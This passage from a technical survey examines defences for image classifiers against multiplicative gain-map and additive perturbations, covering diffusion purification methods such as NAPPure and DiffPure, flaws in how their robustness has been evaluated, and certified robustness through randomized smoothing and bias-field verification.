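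Taking the logarithm makes an additive perturbation larger in dark pixels than in bright ones. Adding 4/255 raises the logarithm by 0.017 at a brightness of 0.9, 0.146 at 0.1 and 0.58 at 0.02. Subtracting 4/255 at 0.02 lowers it by 1.53. The log domain therefore suits gain maps but not additive patterns, which vary with brightness there as gain maps do in the original pixel values.

A different curve can limit both kinds of change. For a ratio bound of 1.04 and an additive limit of 4/255, the defender could replace the logarithm with

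$$t(x) = \operatorname{arsinh}\left(\frac{x}{0.39}\right), \qquad \operatorname{arsinh}(z) = \log\left(z + \sqrt{z^2+1}\right).$$

This curve is nearly straight for dark pixels and close to logarithmic for values well above 0.39. Neither attack alone can change $t(x)$ by more than about 0.04 at any brightness, and black pixels need no special treatment. But this calculation covers only the size of the changes, and smooth patterns would still pass through the filter.

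Averaging logarithms also introduces a bias, because it produces a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one. At an edge between pixel values of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging the logarithms with equal weights gives 0.3, while averaging the values directly gives 0.5. Random factors of 0.96 and 1.04 cause a bias of less than 0.1%, but in the strong, raw speckle of a single radar measurement, the average logarithm of the factors is −0.577, so the filtered image is 44% too dark unless the defender corrects it.

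### Despeckling networks

Radar engineers have long used logarithms to remove speckle. SAR-CNN, one of the first neural networks for this purpose, takes logarithms and then applies a denoising network, as described in *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (Ran, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The paper models speckle as random factors from a Gamma distribution with mean 1.

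Denoising networks outperform traditional filters on ordinary speckle, but an attacker can target the network itself. Ran and colleagues attacked such networks with denoising-PGD, which adds a small pattern to the speckled image to maximise the difference between the network's output and the clean image. This produced rapid oscillations in the restored images. They report that the same attacked image often works against several networks, while traditional methods are hardly affected. In their tests, networks that were better at removing simulated speckle also tended to be less robust.

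Their remedy alternates a denoising network $\mathcal{D}$ with a step of the heat equation, which smooths an image as heat spreads through a plate:

$$z^{k+1} = \mathcal{D}(u^k), \qquad u^{k+1} = z^{k+1} + \tau\,\Delta u^{k+1}.$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much each pixel differs from its surroundings, and $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing, which the user can change after training. Smoothing only once, on the output of a finished SAR-CNN, didn't work, because a larger $\tau$ blurred the picture without removing the oscillations.

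Ran and colleagues also prove that if $\mathcal{D}$ never increases the distance between two inputs, neither does the whole network. This would prevent the defence from amplifying an attack, but the attack could still reach the classifier at full strength. The heat equation is equivalent to a Gaussian blur, so it preserves smooth gain maps. Their experiments used additive attacks and measured image quality, so they don't show how much a despeckling network would help a classifier.

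### What a diffusion purifier assumes

A diffusion purifier knows much more about natural images than a despeckling filter does. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds random noise to the attacked image $x'$ and then removes it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote an earlier result for the probability that this process returns an image $\hat{x}$:

$$P(\hat{x} \mid x') \propto p(\hat{x})\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat{x}-x'\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

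where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $\alpha$ is smaller when DiffPure adds more noise. An ideal DiffPure therefore prefers images that look natural and have a small squared difference from the attacked image.

This formula suggests that DiffPure should remove the fine grain a gain map adds, because grainy images are unlikely under $p$. It should change an image much less if the gain map is smooth, because the image already looks natural. The squared difference also penalises repairs to bright pixels more heavily, because undoing the same percentage change alters them by a larger amount.

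Likelihood maximisation (LM), from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), instead adjusts the image $x$ directly to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\,\|D(x+\sigma n;\sigma)-x\|_2^2,$$

where $n$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is its strength and $D$ is the diffusion model's denoiser. The loss is small when the denoiser can recover $x$ from a noisy copy, as it usually can for natural images.

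Neither method estimates the attacker's perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely reverses a perturbation to recover the original image. More often, it suppresses or redirects the perturbation.

### How NAPPure separates the image from the perturbation

NAPPure assumes that the attacker produced $x' = f(x, e)$, and that the defender knows the type of transformation $f$ but not the clean image $x$ or the parameters $e$. For a blur, $e$ is the grid of weights used to average neighbouring pixels. For a geometric distortion, $e$ is how far each pixel moved.

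By Bayes' rule, the most probable pair maximises $\log p(x) + \log p(e) + \log p(x' \mid x, e)$, assuming that the attacker's parameters don't depend on the image. NAPPure approximates this by minimising

$$\|D(x+\sigma n;\sigma)-x\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\phi(e) + \lambda_2\,\|x'-f(x,e)\|_2^2.$$

The first term favours natural images. The second penalises large perturbations, and the third requires the pair to reproduce the attacked image. The search works as follows:

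1. Set $x$ to the attacked image and $e$ to a value that changes nothing.
2. Add random noise to $x$, denoise the result and compute the first term.
3. Take one gradient step on $x$ to reduce the first and third terms.
4. Take one gradient step on $e$ to reduce the second and third terms.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then classify $x$ and discard $e$.

For occlusion, the position and size of the covered patch have no useful gradient, so Nan and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the transformation.

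Ordinary purification is a special case of NAPPure. If $f(x,e) = x + e$ and there is no penalty on $e$, then $e = x' - x$ reproduces the attacked image exactly for any $x$, so the second and third terms vanish and leave the LM objective. NAPPure can therefore improve on LM only if the transformation or the penalty rules out some explanations of the attacked image.

### NAPPure's results

Nan and colleagues tested NAPPure on 512 traffic-sign photographs from the GTSRB dataset, at 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The additive limit was 24/255, and adversarial training used the same type of attack as the test. NAPPure-joint combines all four transformations, so the defender needs to know only that the attack is one of the four.

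| Defence | Blur | Occlusion | Distortion | Average of these three | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.42 | 13.67 | 1.56 | 24.2 | 3.12 |
| Adversarial training | 61.72 | 19.92 | 19.72 | 33.8 | 47.85 |
| DiffPure | 61.52 | 46.29 | 21.88 | 43.2 | 60.74 |
| LM | 53.32 | 13.67 | 8.79 | 25.3 | 79.07 |
| NAPPure | 86.91 | 74.22 | 51.37 | 70.8 | 83.20 |
| NAPPure-joint | 76.17 | 57.23 | 37.37 | 56.9 | 66.40 |

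LM did well against additive attacks but hardly better than no defence against the other three. NAPPure was weakest against distortion, at 51.37%, still more than twice DiffPure's score. NAPPure-joint averaged 59.29% over all four attacks, compared with 73.93% for the version given the perturbation type. When the attacker applied weaker versions of all four perturbations to the same image, NAPPure-joint scored 54.49% and DiffPure 30.00%.

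The advantage was smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, NAPPure-joint averaged 59.72% over the four attacks and DiffPure 57.82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 512 images. On 512 ImageNet photographs, NAPPure averaged 37.79% and DiffPure 29.62%, but against blur alone they scored 21.48% and 20.83%. Modelling the attack seems to help less when the images are more varied, at least for blur.

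The method also needs careful tuning. When Nan and colleagues varied $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for distorted traffic signs, accuracy ranged from 4% to 57%. More rounds didn't always help. Against occlusion, robust accuracy was 72.26% after 200 rounds and 74.22% after 500, but only 60.74% after 1,000, probably because the search fitted the perturbation too closely. The defence was less sensitive to changes in the attack's size. A version designed for 5 by 5 blurs scored 91.80% against 3 by 3 blurs.

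### Attacking a defence that runs a search

The table may overstate NAPPure's robustness. Nan and colleagues describe their attack as white-box but don't explain how they computed gradients through up to 500 purification rounds. They also don't mention averaging gradients over the purifier's random noise.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, explain how this kind of evaluation can go wrong. Suppose the purifier changes the image in small steps to reduce a loss $G$:

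$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\nabla G(z_t).$$

An attacker needs the matrix $I - \eta H_t$, which describes how a change in $z_t$ affects $z_{t+1}$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of $G$. By default, PyTorch treats the inner gradient $\nabla G(z_t)$ as a constant when it computes the attacker's gradient. This drops $H_t$ and leaves only $I$, as if the purifier passed every change through untouched.

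Suppose each step shrinks some pattern by 10%. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% remains, but the faulty gradient is computed as if all of it survived. The attacker then wastes effort on patterns that the purifier removes, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

Wesego and Rooshenas found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier that also optimises its input. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions were 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Both fell to 0.0% when the missing derivatives were restored. NAPPure updates the image in a similar way, so its results need the same check.

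### Later tests of diffusion purifiers

DiffPure is also hard to attack correctly, because it runs the denoising network dozens of times. *ADBM* (2024) explains that memory limits make the full gradient difficult to compute. Many evaluations therefore used BPDA, which assumes that the defence leaves its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds this assumption reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression, but not for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably alter even clean images.

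Attacks with better gradients have substantially lowered estimates of diffusion purification's robust accuracy. Wesego and Rooshenas list DiffPure at 81.40% on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and 51.25% under PGD with gradients computed through the purifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 46.84% for diffusion purification with full gradients. Nan and colleagues reported 79.10% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, close to the BPDA result. They used a different diffusion model, but the high score still suggests their attack was too weak.

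Kassis and colleagues corrected several errors in earlier gradient code and tested DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Because purification is random, an attacker who can resubmit an image may eventually succeed. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when any misclassification in ten purifications counted as a failure, and 39.45% when the defender took a majority vote over the ten.

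Smooth perturbations were even more effective. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that passes its changes through learned smoothing filters and uses a perceptual measure to limit how different the result looks. Even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. The attack isn't a gain map and has no ratio bound, but the result supports the concern that diffusion purifiers leave smooth changes in place.

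However, some purifiers that optimise their input resisted this attack much better. AAOpt, an earlier defence by Wesego and Rooshenas, searches for a likely image while a second model estimates whether the difference from the attacked image resembles an adversarial pattern. TARO-2-AA improves on AAOpt by combining denoising at several noise levels. Under the smooth attack on CIFAR-10, AAOpt kept 85.41% accuracy and TARO-2-AA kept 90.10%, while DiffPure kept 0%. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole search, AAOpt kept 85.54% and TARO-2-AA kept 87.50%.

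These results suggest that modelling the perturbation can help even against an adaptive attacker. But the developers ran the tests themselves, on 64 images per trial for the smooth attack and 128 for AutoAttack, and independent tests could find stronger attacks. The choice of attack can also change the score substantially. TARO-2, which has no model of the perturbation, scored 88.27% against PGD with a one-step gradient approximation, but 71.09% against AutoAttack with the full search.

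### A version for gain maps

NAPPure could be adapted to gain maps by setting

$$f(x,e) = x \odot \exp(e), \qquad |e_i| \le \log c.$$

This proposal is untested. The search would start at $e = 0$, which leaves the image unchanged. After each step, it would return any $e_i$ outside the limits to the nearest permitted value.

The limits or a penalty would be essential. Without them, $e = \log(x'/x)$ explains the attacked image exactly for any clean image without black pixels, and the method becomes LM again. A natural penalty is $\phi(e) = \sum_i e_i^2$. If the pair must reproduce the attacked image exactly, the search then minimises

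$$-\log p(x) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \left(\log x'_i - \log x_i\right)^2.$$

This penalises a 4% correction equally at every brightness, whereas ordinary purification penalises it more at bright pixels. The model can't represent a change to a black pixel, so it would need an additive term to handle additive attacks.

Testing the proposal might be computationally feasible. NAPPure's main text gives 500 rounds for every experiment, but its appendix lists 20 for additive attacks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. Small gain maps also leave the attacked image close to the original, so a short search might be enough. If so, an attacker could compute exact gradients through every round. It would be most informative to compare the defence with LM under the same attack, because this would show whether modelling the gain helps.

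### Why the scene and the gain are hard to separate

Each attacked pixel gives one number, but the defender wants two, the original value and the factor. For any array of positive numbers $q$,

$$x \odot m = (x \odot q) \odot (m / q),$$

so many combinations of scene and gain map produce exactly the same image. If an attacked pixel is 0.52 and the ratio bound is 1.04, the original could be anything from 0.50 to about 0.541. The pixel alone gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

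A defence can choose between these explanations only by making assumptions about scenes, gain maps or both. For random speckle, weak assumptions are enough. Jana (2026), in *Minimax Theory of Likelihood-Based Deep Learning for Speckle Regression*, studies measurements of the form

$$y_i = f^*(x_i)\,\xi_i + \tau_i,$$

where $f^*(x_i)$ is the true signal at location $x_i$, and $\xi_i$ and $\tau_i$ are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. The average measurement is zero whatever the signal is, so ordinary least squares can't recover it. But stronger signals make the measurements more spread out, and a method based on their likelihood can use this. Jana proves that when the signal is smooth, the error shrinks with more data almost as fast as it would under additive noise alone.

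Random multiplicative noise is therefore not fundamentally harder to remove than additive noise. But the proof assumes that the factors are drawn independently from a known distribution, and an attacker has no reason to choose them that way. The factors in this theory also vary around zero, unlike gains between 0.96 and 1.04.

A diffusion model provides a strong assumption about scenes, which should help with fine-grained gain maps because natural photographs rarely contain such grain. It helps much less with smooth gain maps. If a grey wall gets 4% darker from left to right, the cause could be the paint, the lighting or an attacker, and all three pictures look natural. Penalising large gains doesn't resolve this, because the penalty is lowest when the estimated gain map changes nothing, which leaves the attack in place.

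A defender who has many attacked images can estimate the perturbation if the attacker applied the same gain map to all of them. The defender averages the logarithms of the attacked images and subtracts the average for clean images, which leaves an estimate of $\log m$. If the logarithm of a pixel's brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.7, then 10,000 attacked images would give the logarithm of each factor to within about 0.007, accurate enough to detect a 4% change. An attacker could prevent this by computing a new gain map for each image.

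## Can resistance to both kinds of attack be proved?

Resistance to both kinds of attack can be proved for some images. A certificate proves that no perturbation in a stated set can change a classifier's prediction for a given image. On CIFAR-10, the usual certificates for added patterns can also cover gain maps with a ratio bound of 1.04, but a strong recent method achieves this for fewer than half of the test images. On larger photographs, these certificates are far too weak to cover such maps. Much larger changes are provably harmless for many images if the attacker must use one factor for the whole image, or factors that vary smoothly.

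### Randomized smoothing

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certificate, is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. Most certificates for large networks rely on randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier $f$ into a new one by voting:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy.
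2. Classify each copy with $f$.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large an attack this vote can withstand. Suppose a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. No added pattern with an $\ell_2$ size below

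$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can then change the result. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 90% vote, it is 0.64.

The proof finds the worst possible $f$. An attack $d$ shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one whose share falls most after this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $d$. It gives the winning label to a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|d\|_2/\sigma)$ of the shifted cloud, which stays above one half as long as $\|d\|_2 < R$. The proof assumes nothing about the network. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger set of attacks can be certified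 from the vote shares alone.

The defender must estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,000 copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance of error. Even if every copy gets the same label, this shows only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.2\sigma$. Large radii therefore need strong noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

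### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on images with so much noise. Denoised smoothing places a denoiser in front of the classifier, and the certificate still holds because $f$ is the two combined. The denoiser only has to remove the defender's noise, and the proof remains valid even if the attacker's pattern is still there.

The most accurate versions use a diffusion model that removes the noise in one step. Hedayatnia and colleagues show that the denoised image equals the clean image plus $\sigma$ times the model's error in estimating the noise. They use gradient steps to find noise that causes misclassification, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at different $\ell_2$ radii.

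| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 43.0 | 22.0 | 37 | 12 |
| Adversarial training for smoothing, no denoiser (SmoothAdv) | 63.4 | 39.6 | – | – |
| First version of denoised smoothing | 41.0 | 19.0 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 45.2 | 23.0 | 54 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 57.0 | 42.8 | 59 | 22 |
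| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.8 | 46.6 | 64 | 29 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues used 500 test images for CIFAR-10 and only 100 for ImageNet, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### Does an additive certificate cover gain maps?

If no pixel reaches the ceiling, the largest $\ell_2$ change within a ratio bound $c$ is

$$(c-1)\,\|x\|_2 = (c-1)\,r\sqrt{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $r$ is their root-mean-square brightness. For a CIFAR-10 image ($n = 3072$) with $r = 0.5$ and $c = 1.04$, the change is about 1.1. An additive pattern limited to 4/255 has an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.87, so a certificate with a radius of 1.1 covers an attacker who can choose either attack.

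The best certified accuracy in the table at a radius of 1.0 is 46.6%, and it can't be higher at 1.1. Images with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.45 or less need a radius of only 1.0. If the attacker applies both perturbations to the same image at full strength, the required radius rises to about 2.0.

ImageNet photographs are much harder to certify because each has 150,528 values at 224 by 224 pixels, so the same 4% change has a size of about 7.8. Even a radius of 3.0, which the best method reaches for 29% of images, covers a ratio bound of only about 1.015. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing still certifies only small attacks and lowers accuracy on clean images.

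Failing to certify an image doesn't mean that a successful gain map exists. A certificate with an $\ell_2$ radius slightly above 1.0 must also cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which neither attack allows, so the defender is trying to prove more than necessary. Adversarially trained networks do much better than this in attack tests on CIFAR-10, but those tests don't prove that no stronger attack exists.

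### Smoothing over the factors

A certificate designed for gain maps needs noise that grows with brightness. The defender can't simply add such noise and apply the same theorem, because the attacker changes the brightness and therefore also the amount of noise. Multiplying by random factors solves this problem. Let the defender classify copies of the form $x \odot \exp(n)$, where each $n_i$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker has already applied a gain map $m$, the copies are

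$$(x \odot m) \odot \exp(n) = x \odot \exp(\log m + n).$$

The attack shifts the centre of the Gaussian noise from 0 to $\log m$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies directly, and the prediction can't change if

$$\|\log m\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Black pixels don't count towards the norm, because their factors have no effect.

For a CIFAR-10 image without black pixels, a ratio bound of 1.04 requires a radius of $\sqrt{3072} \times \log 1.04 \approx 2.17$. At $\sigma = 1$, this takes a vote of about 98.5%. Such noise is severe, since about a third of the factors are below 0.37 or above 2.72. With 10,000 copies, the defender can't reduce $\sigma$ below about 0.68 and still certify this radius, and at that level a typical factor still roughly halves or doubles a pixel's value. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the defender would need about a million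 copies, even if the vote were unanimous.

Additive smoothing needs similarly strong noise. To certify a radius of 1.1 with 10,000 copies, $\sigma$ must be at least 0.35, or about 70% of the image's root-mean-square brightness. But the two kinds of noise affect dark and bright pixels differently. Additive noise of 0.35 would obscure a pixel with a brightness of 0.1, while the multiplicative noise would usually leave it between 0.05 and 0.2. At a brightness of 0.9, the multiplicative noise is stronger. Nobody seems to have tested which kind preserves more accuracy.

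Multiplicative smoothing looks most promising for images that are mostly black. A ratio bound of 1.04 requires a radius of only 0.48 for an MNIST digit with 150 non-black pixels, but about 15 for an ImageNet photograph. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate stronger noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, which should offset part of this increase.

### One gain for the whole image

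If the attacker must multiply every pixel by the same factor $k$, the defender needs only one random factor per copy, and the condition becomes $|\log k| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Proving resistance to a doubling of brightness then requires a radius of only 0.69, which the defender reaches at $\sigma = 0.5$ if about 92% of the copies vote for the same class. Proving resistance to a separate factor of up to 2 at every pixel would require a radius of 38.

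Clipping breaks the one-factor guarantee. If an attacker doubles an image with pixels of 0.2 and 0.8, the first becomes 0.4 but the second is clipped to 1. If the defender then multiplies the image by a random factor of 0.5, the resulting copy has pixels of 0.2 and 0.5. No single factor turns the original image into that copy, so the proof no longer applies. Dimming causes no clipping, so the guarantee still holds for attack factors below 1, apart from rounding errors.

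The guarantee for separate factors still holds after clipping. If a factor of 2 is applied to a pixel of 0.8, clipping limits the result to 1, so the actual factor is 1.25. This is closer to 1 than the intended factor, so clipping cannot increase the norm of $\log m$. Rounding also produces another gain map, unless it turns a pixel black. However, the defender must use the ratios after rounding, because these can be larger for dark pixels.

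Rounding causes a similar problem for other transformations with few parameters. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) explain that two rounded or interpolated transformations in a row don't exactly equal a single one. For example, rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 degrees produces slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 15 degrees. Their certificates therefore include a bound on the difference.

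### Gamma correction

In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko certify classifiers against gamma correction, whose exponents multiply:

$$(x^\gamma)^\beta = x^{\gamma\beta}.$$

The defender raises each copy to a random power $\beta$ and takes a vote. The noise must be positive and centred near 1, the exponent that changes nothing. An exponential distribution would put too much weight near zero. Muravev and Petiushko instead use a Rayleigh distribution, with density

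$$\frac{z}{s^2}\,e^{-z^2/(2s^2)}, \qquad z \ge 0,$$

and choose $s \approx 0.85$ to make the median 1. With $p_B = 1 - p_A$, the prediction can't change for any exponent between

$$\gamma_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\log p_A}{\log \frac12}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\log (1-p_A)}{\log \frac12}}.$$

A 90% vote covers exponents from 0.39 to 1.82, and a 99% vote covers those from 0.12 to 2.58.

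The defender could instead add Gaussian noise to the logarithm of the exponent. The range would then extend by the same ratio in both directions, while the Rayleigh range extends further towards small exponents, which brighten the image. In tests on CIFAR-10, Rayleigh noise gave higher certified accuracy than Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise for small exponents, but not for all exponents. The reciprocal of a Rayleigh variable favoured large exponents instead, though less strongly. Muravev and Petiushko attribute the difference to gamma correction itself, which makes different images harder to tell apart when the exponent is large. An exponent of 10 turns a pixel of 0.5 almost black, at 0.001, while an exponent of 0.1 raises it only to 0.93.

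Gamma correction keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so it avoids clipping, but rounding still reduces how many images can be certified. When Muravev and Petiushko ignored rounding, they certified 81% of CIFAR-10 images for exponents from 0.154 to 2.44, and 63% of ImageNet images for exponents from 0.100 to 2.68. With 8-bit images, they certified only 13% to 33% of CIFAR-10 images, for much narrower ranges of exponents. The best of these results covered exponents from 0.86 to 1.15.

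They smoothed the classifier twice, first with additive noise to absorb the rounding error and then with random exponents. Each exponent needed its own noisy copies, so 40 exponents with 50 copies each took 2,000 classifications. They also set the error bound to cover only 90% of images and deducted the remaining risk from the vote.

Their tests suggest that voting mainly makes a proof possible, rather than making the network more robust. Without rounding, the smoothed network withstood about the same exponents as a network that was trained on random gamma corrections but didn't use voting.

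### Brightness and contrast together

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) gives a certificate that covers an additive and a multiplicative change together. The attacker turns the image $x$ into $e^k(x+b)$, where $b$ shifts the brightness of every pixel and $e^k$ is a single gain, called contrast in the paper.

The two changes interact. Applying $(k_1, b_1)$ and then $(k_2, b_2)$ gives

$$e^{k_1+k_2}\left(x + b_1 + e^{-k_1}b_2\right),$$

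so the attacker's gain rescales the defender's brightness noise. Li and colleagues first calculate how far this rescaling could lower the winning vote, then treat the rest of the attack as a shift. If the defender's noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ for $k$ and $\tau$ for $b$, the prediction can't change when

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b}{e^{-k}\tau}\right)^2} < \frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_B)\right),$$

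where $\tilde p_A$ and $\tilde p_B$ are the bounds on the vote shares after the first step.

For changes of up to 40% in both contrast and brightness, the certified accuracy was 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on ImageNet. Adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to 9.6% and 0.0%, respectively. But the attacker controls only two numbers, the contrast and brightness changes. The certificate also does not account for the clipping of pixel values at white, although increasing pixel values by 40% would alone push every pixel above 0.71 past that limit.

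Li and colleagues also certify some combinations that include a free additive pattern. On CIFAR-10, they certified 64.2% accuracy against a combination of rotations of up to 10 degrees, brightness shifts of up to 10% and an added pattern with an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.05. This combination doesn't include a gain, because the brightness shift is additive. The added pattern is tiny, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.2/255.

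*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to other combinations. It bounds how quickly the vote can change as the attacker increases the transformation. For gains from 0.6 to 1.4, the method certified 68% of ImageNet images using log-normal noise, the one-factor version of multiplying by $\exp(n)$. Some of its bounds are estimated from random samples, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

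### Smooth gain maps

Smooth gain maps pass easily through denoisers, but they are easier to certify than free ones because fewer numbers describe them. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) and Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, certify them without voting. A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness, such as the one that uneven magnetic fields cause in MRI scans. Henriksen and Lomuscio define the attack as

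$$x' = x \odot B_m + B_a,$$

where $B_m$ and $B_a$ are polynomials in the pixel's horizontal and vertical position. A third-order polynomial has 16 coefficients.

For a fixed image, the attacked pixels depend linearly on these coefficients. Henriksen and Lomuscio therefore put a layer in front of the classifier that turns the coefficients into an image, followed by a layer that clips its pixels. A verifier then calculates the range of values that each neuron can take for all permitted coefficients. If the correct class always has the highest score, the certificate holds with no sampling error and accounts for clipping.

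The simplest verifier tracks a separate minimum and maximum for each neuron, which ignores how the pixels change together. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that, for a uniform shift in brightness, this verifier gives the same bounds as if every pixel could change independently. Their preferred method writes the bounds as linear expressions in the coefficients, which preserves much of the information about how the pixels change together.

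Networks were trained with each method and tested against multiplicative fields. At the largest setting, a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network trained with linear expressions had 76.6% clean accuracy and 62.9% certified accuracy. With the simpler bounds, these figures were 46.3% and 35.2%. An ordinary network had 82.9% clean accuracy but 0% certified accuracy. Giving robustness more weight in training raised the best certified accuracy to 66.1%.

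The paper prints the largest setting as 40, which presumably means 40%. The constant coefficient would then range from 0.6 to 1.4, and the other 15 could each add or subtract up to 0.4/15. In the corner where all these terms are largest, the factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8. That range is far wider than a ratio bound of 1.04 allows, but the certificate covers only smooth polynomials, which excludes fine ripples and most lightness curves. The definition also allows an additive field, but the experiments don't include one.

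*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes a similar task that researchers can use to compare verifiers. This CIFAR-10 benchmark has 16 bias-field coefficients, a perturbation limit of 0.06 and a time limit of five minutes per case.

### Separate limits for every pixel

The same kind of verifier could certify a free gain map and a free additive pattern together. If the attacker multiplies first and then adds, each attacked pixel lies within

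$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{x_i}{c} - \varepsilon\right) \le x'_i \le \min(1,\ c\,x_i + \varepsilon).$$

Henriksen and Lomuscio note that their verification methods accept a different interval for each input. A defender could therefore use these limits without enclosing them in an $\ell_2$ ball or adding noise.

The linear-expression method is difficult to use here because its computation grows with the number of inputs, from about 35 ordinary passes through the network for 16 coefficients to more than 6,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, plus the computation needed to bound the final scores. The simpler interval method remains practical, and its disadvantage should matter less here because the attacker can change each pixel separately. But its bounds still get looser from layer to layer, so the network would probably need training against these particular intervals before the method could prove resistance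 for a useful share of images.
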